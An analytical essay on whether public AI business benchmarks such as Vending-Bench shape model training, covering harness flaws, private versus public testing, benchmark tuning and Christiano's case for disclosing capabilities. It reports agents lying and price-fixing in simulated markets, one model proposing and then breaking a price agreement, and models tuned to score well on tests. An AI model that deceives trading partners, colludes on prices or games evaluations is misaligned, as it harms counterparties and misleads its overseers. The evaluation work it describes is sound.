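Grok 4 led the first version of Vending-Bench in 2025, and Labenz roughly estimated that it made four times as much as the human player. Petersson explained that Grok had often skipped to the next morning, so its best runs covered perhaps three times as much simulated time as other models' best runs within the 2,000-step limit. Labenz found that Grok and the human earned roughly the same per day. Andon Labs had not told the agents about the limit, so the success of Grok's strategy may have been partly luck. A developer that copied xAI's training because of the score might have ended up with an agent that had mainly learned to skip days.

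A failure caused by a fault in the harness may not call for new training. The first version sent the agent a standard reminder whenever it failed to use a tool, and Petersson accepted that the repetition might have confused some agents. He thought the failures were still informative, because an agent that such a reminder can confuse is far from superintelligence. That is a fair reply if the aim is to measure how close agents are to running firms alone, but a developer deciding whether to pay for new training also needs to know whether removing the reminder would fix the problem.

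To make the machine more profitable, the founders suggested changes to the harness. Petersson would let the agent put products with steady sales on a fixed ordering schedule and keep only a few slots for experiments. Labenz would have the agent start each decision afresh, with the current stock, the last ten days' sales and some notes from a manager.

In the Latent Space interview, co-host Swyx suggested letting each model read its own traces and rewrite its instructions before the scored run. This would help separate the two kinds of remedy. If an agent stopped overspending after the rewrite, it would not need new weights, but if it continued, training would be a more likely remedy. The test could still mislead, because a model might fail after making its own harness worse. The founders had found that models are poor at judging which tools they need and tend to build overcomplicated stock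 systems.

Changing the harness is a weaker remedy for misconduct, because customers write their own instructions. Andon Labs found that agents behaved well when the prompt based their score only on ethics, and worse when it described the business as a simulation that affected nobody. Petersson expects many users to write aggressive prompts, and he isn't convinced that a model should break the law because a prompt encourages it. A developer that agrees can't rely on customers' prompts, so it has good reason to look at training.

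Trends across model generations also help developers choose what to train. In Butter-Bench, another Andon Labs test, a language model directs a household robot. When one robot could not recharge, the Claude model directing it wrote pages of despair and a musical about its docking problems. Later models did this much less. Petersson concludes that the behaviours to worry about are those that grow from one model to the next. These probably won't disappear without special training, while failures that shrink with every release probably don't need it.

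### What publication adds to private tests

Developers already have private tests of this kind. Andon Labs began by building unpublished evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic was one of its first customers. Andon's founders say that most of the leading AI companies now have their own vending machines. Anthropic saw the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview earlier and in more detail than the public did, and when the founders spoke about the model, they could repeat only what Anthropic had published in the system card.

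An invented example shows how much private tests can reduce the value of a public benchmark. Suppose agents run out of cash in 40 per cent of runs. One training method would lower this to 10 per cent, another would do nothing, and the developer can use only one. If it chooses at random, the average result is 25 per cent. If its private tests identify the better method three times in four, the average is 17.5 per cent. If a public benchmark raises this to four times in five, the average falls to 16 per cent. The benchmark therefore lowers the average by 1.5 percentage points for this developer, compared with 9 for a developer with no private tests.

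Publication helps most where private testing is weak. A small company or university group without an Andon Labs contract can learn from a published failure. Large developers may gain more from the comparison with their competitors. In spring 2026, Andon Labs reported, from about ten runs per model, that lying and price-fixing had been common in each new Claude model since Opus 4.6 but almost never occurred in OpenAI's or Google's recent models. The comparison suggested to Anthropic that the behaviour was avoidable, which tests of Claude alone could not have shown. The contrast lasted only until July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price agreement and then undercut it.

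Outsiders can also find faults in a published test, as Labenz did when he asked about earnings per day. The second version of Vending-Bench does not have the flaw he found.

Public results might also put pressure on developers. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that he hoped reporting such results would become standard, so that a missing result would stand out. This was still far from standard when Grok 4 launched. Petersson thought xAI probably would not have invited Andon Labs if Grok had come fourth. As long as developers choose which results to promote, the public will hear mostly about successes, which are a poor guide to what still needs training.

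### Tuning a model to the benchmark

Developers can tune their models to a public test, deliberately or through many small choices. Koyejo warns that this can make a benchmark unreliable even as a rough guide. If one developer trains heavily for the test and another doesn't, their models may be ranked in the wrong order.

Reading about a benchmark is not enough to do well on it. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the Vending-Bench paper and still came twelfth. But an agent trained in the simulator, or in a close copy, could appear to have learned how to run a business when it had only learned the usual size of a good order and the usual price of a can.

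Petersson has described a variation that would expose this. The simulator could have an absurd economy in which a machine sells 5,000 items a day and customers prefer a $20 Snickers bar to a $1 Coca-Cola. An agent that learns from its own sales could adapt, but one that relies on memorised prices would do badly. The figures below are invented.

| | Gain in the usual simulator | Gain in the altered simulator |
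|---|---|---|
| Training method A | $3,000 | $200 |
| Training method B | $1,500 | $1,300 |

A developer that saw only results from the usual simulator would choose method A, although method B seems to teach something more general. The altered economy has to stay private or change regularly, because developers could tune their models to it too. Dollar gains in different economies aren't strictly comparable, so the researchers should check how both methods rank in several altered economies.

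### What would count as evidence

A convincing case that a public benchmark had changed training would need a dated sequence of events. The benchmark's publisher would first describe a failure. A developer would later name a training change it made in response, and compare two versions of the model that differ only in that change. The new version would fail less often in the benchmark and also do better on tasks unrelated to shops. The developer would also have to say that its private tests had missed the problem, because otherwise publication would have made no difference.

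Improvement on unrelated tasks matters because it suggests that the model was not merely tuned to the benchmark. How much improvement to expect is uncertain, and Epoch AI treats how far reinforcement learning generalises beyond its training tasks as an open question. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained on, but there is less evidence that gains extend to work that is hard to check automatically. A company that sells shopkeeping agents might still find a change worthwhile if it only reduced overspending.

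Few developers trained models for long contexts when the first Vending-Bench agents collapsed. Later models from several companies coped much better, but their developers might well have made the same changes without the benchmark. Google was already promoting contexts of a million tokens, as Petersson pointed out, and the spread of coding agents soon gave every developer its own reason to train for long tasks. The benchmark was also little known in its first two months.

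People without access to a developer's records could compare how fast scores improve before and after a benchmark's publication. Suppose that scores for budgeting and for an unrelated skill both rise by 2 points a month until a benchmark exposes poor budgeting. Afterwards, budgeting scores rise by 5 points a month and scores for the other skill by 3. The change in the other skill suggests that progress in general sped up by 1 point a month, so publication might explain the remaining 2 points of the speed-up in budgeting. But customers might have started asking for better budgeting at the same time, so comparing several benchmarks with different publication dates would be a stronger test.

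### Whether success would be harmful

Some people who fear powerful AI would see it as a drawback if business benchmarks helped developers decide what to train. Developers have a strong commercial reason to make a model better at running a shop, but none to make it better at designing biological weapons. They can also use a business benchmark score to advertise a model to customers, even if regulators treat that score as a warning.

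Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation in which METR began, argued in 2023 that sharing information about the abilities and limits of AI systems significantly reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment. This information included test tasks, results and descriptions of agents' weaknesses. He reasoned that a developer that underestimates its own system will take too few precautions, and may wrongly assume that the system can't tell a test from the real world. Governments, too, respond largely to what they believe AI can do. He thought outsiders learn more from published results than model builders do, because the builders already know their models well. He put the benefits at five to ten times the harm from faster development, but called this a wild guess.

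Part of his reasoning concerned timing. Investment that arrives early uses up easy improvements, so progress is slower later. A later day may also be worth more than a present one, because researchers and governments can prepare better when they have powerful systems to study. His figures amount to this:

net effect of speeding up by one day = *g* × *v* − 1

Here *g* is the number of days regained later and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a present one. Christiano guessed that *g* was about 0.5 and *v* at least 2, so the gain would at least cancel the loss. He thought any *g* from 0 to 0.9 was reasonable. With *v* at 2, the net effect could range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days.

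These guesses are now dated. Christiano expected *g* to be high in fields that received little investment, as work on agents did in 2023, and low in fields with heavy investment. Developers now train agents on a large scale, so by his reasoning *g* should be lower today. One more benchmark may also speed up their work less than it would have in 2023, which would make the downside smaller too.

Christiano also considered agents relatively safe because they worked through written steps that people could read. A critic replied at the time that developers would soon train agents by reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which would make them harder to inspect. The training experiments in StoreBench and SMB Bench fit that prediction. The objection doesn't affect Christiano's separate argument that people need to understand what AI can do.

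Open Philanthropy also considered whether new benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, and decided that the risk was real but smaller than the benefit. Its view is not independent of Christiano's, since it disclosed that he was married to Ajeya Cotra, who led the programme. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks with obvious consequences, such as Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to ask an AI system to make a million dollars. It held games and other artificial settings to a higher standard, because sceptics and believers would interpret the same score differently. A benchmark that simulates a kiosk might face the same objection.

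The disagreement continued in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Charlie_Guthmann, 2026), a post that asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum whether such work does more good than harm. The benefits it listed were better forecasts, earlier warnings, tools for verifying international treaties and a clearer idea of which defences to build. Its reasons against were faster development and doubt that a test result would ever create enough political pressure.

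The replies were mostly pessimistic. One participant argued that people with power ignore warnings from tests, and that companies had released models despite troubling results. Another thought that only an obvious change in what AI can do, or an accident, would move the public. Participants also thought that benchmarks speed up development by attracting investors and helping companies improve their models. These are predictions about how people react, and a few examples can't settle them. If they are right, the main benefit that Christiano expected would largely disappear, while benchmarks would still speed up development.

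The claim that developers can learn what to train from a public benchmark is hard to reconcile with a common defence of such benchmarks, which is that developers already have so many that another will hardly change their pace. A benchmark with too little effect to speed up development probably wouldn't redirect it either.

A defender could avoid the contradiction by saying that developers learn little from the benchmark while outsiders learn a lot, but would then have to give up the claim about training. The defender could instead say that the benchmark redirects training towards problems that developers would otherwise neglect, such as lying to suppliers. That is plausible for Vending-Bench Arena, where the traces reveal misconduct that increases the balance. It is less plausible for overspending, which any company selling business agents will want to fix.

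### Keeping the test from developers

Some critics accept measurement but don't want developers to have access to the tests. They think a benchmark of capabilities is probably harmful by default if developers can run it repeatedly and watch the score rise. Supporters of openness have asked whether, if publishing what AI can do is harmful, people should also try to suppress what is already known. The critics reply that a public report that an agent went bankrupt gives a developer only one fact, while access to the simulator lets the developer try a thousand changes and keep those that work.

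For a business benchmark, this would mean that an independent group keeps the simulator private, tests each model once after release and publishes the balances with selected traces. Developers could no longer train in the simulator or use it to compare hundreds of unreleased versions. They could still build similar simulated shops from a published description, and a record balance would still attract investors. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to spot a flaw such as the limit of 2,000 steps.

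It would also conflict with how companies like Andon Labs make money. Andon Labs won its early customers by putting evaluations on a server and letting the customers use them for free until they decided the results were worth paying for.
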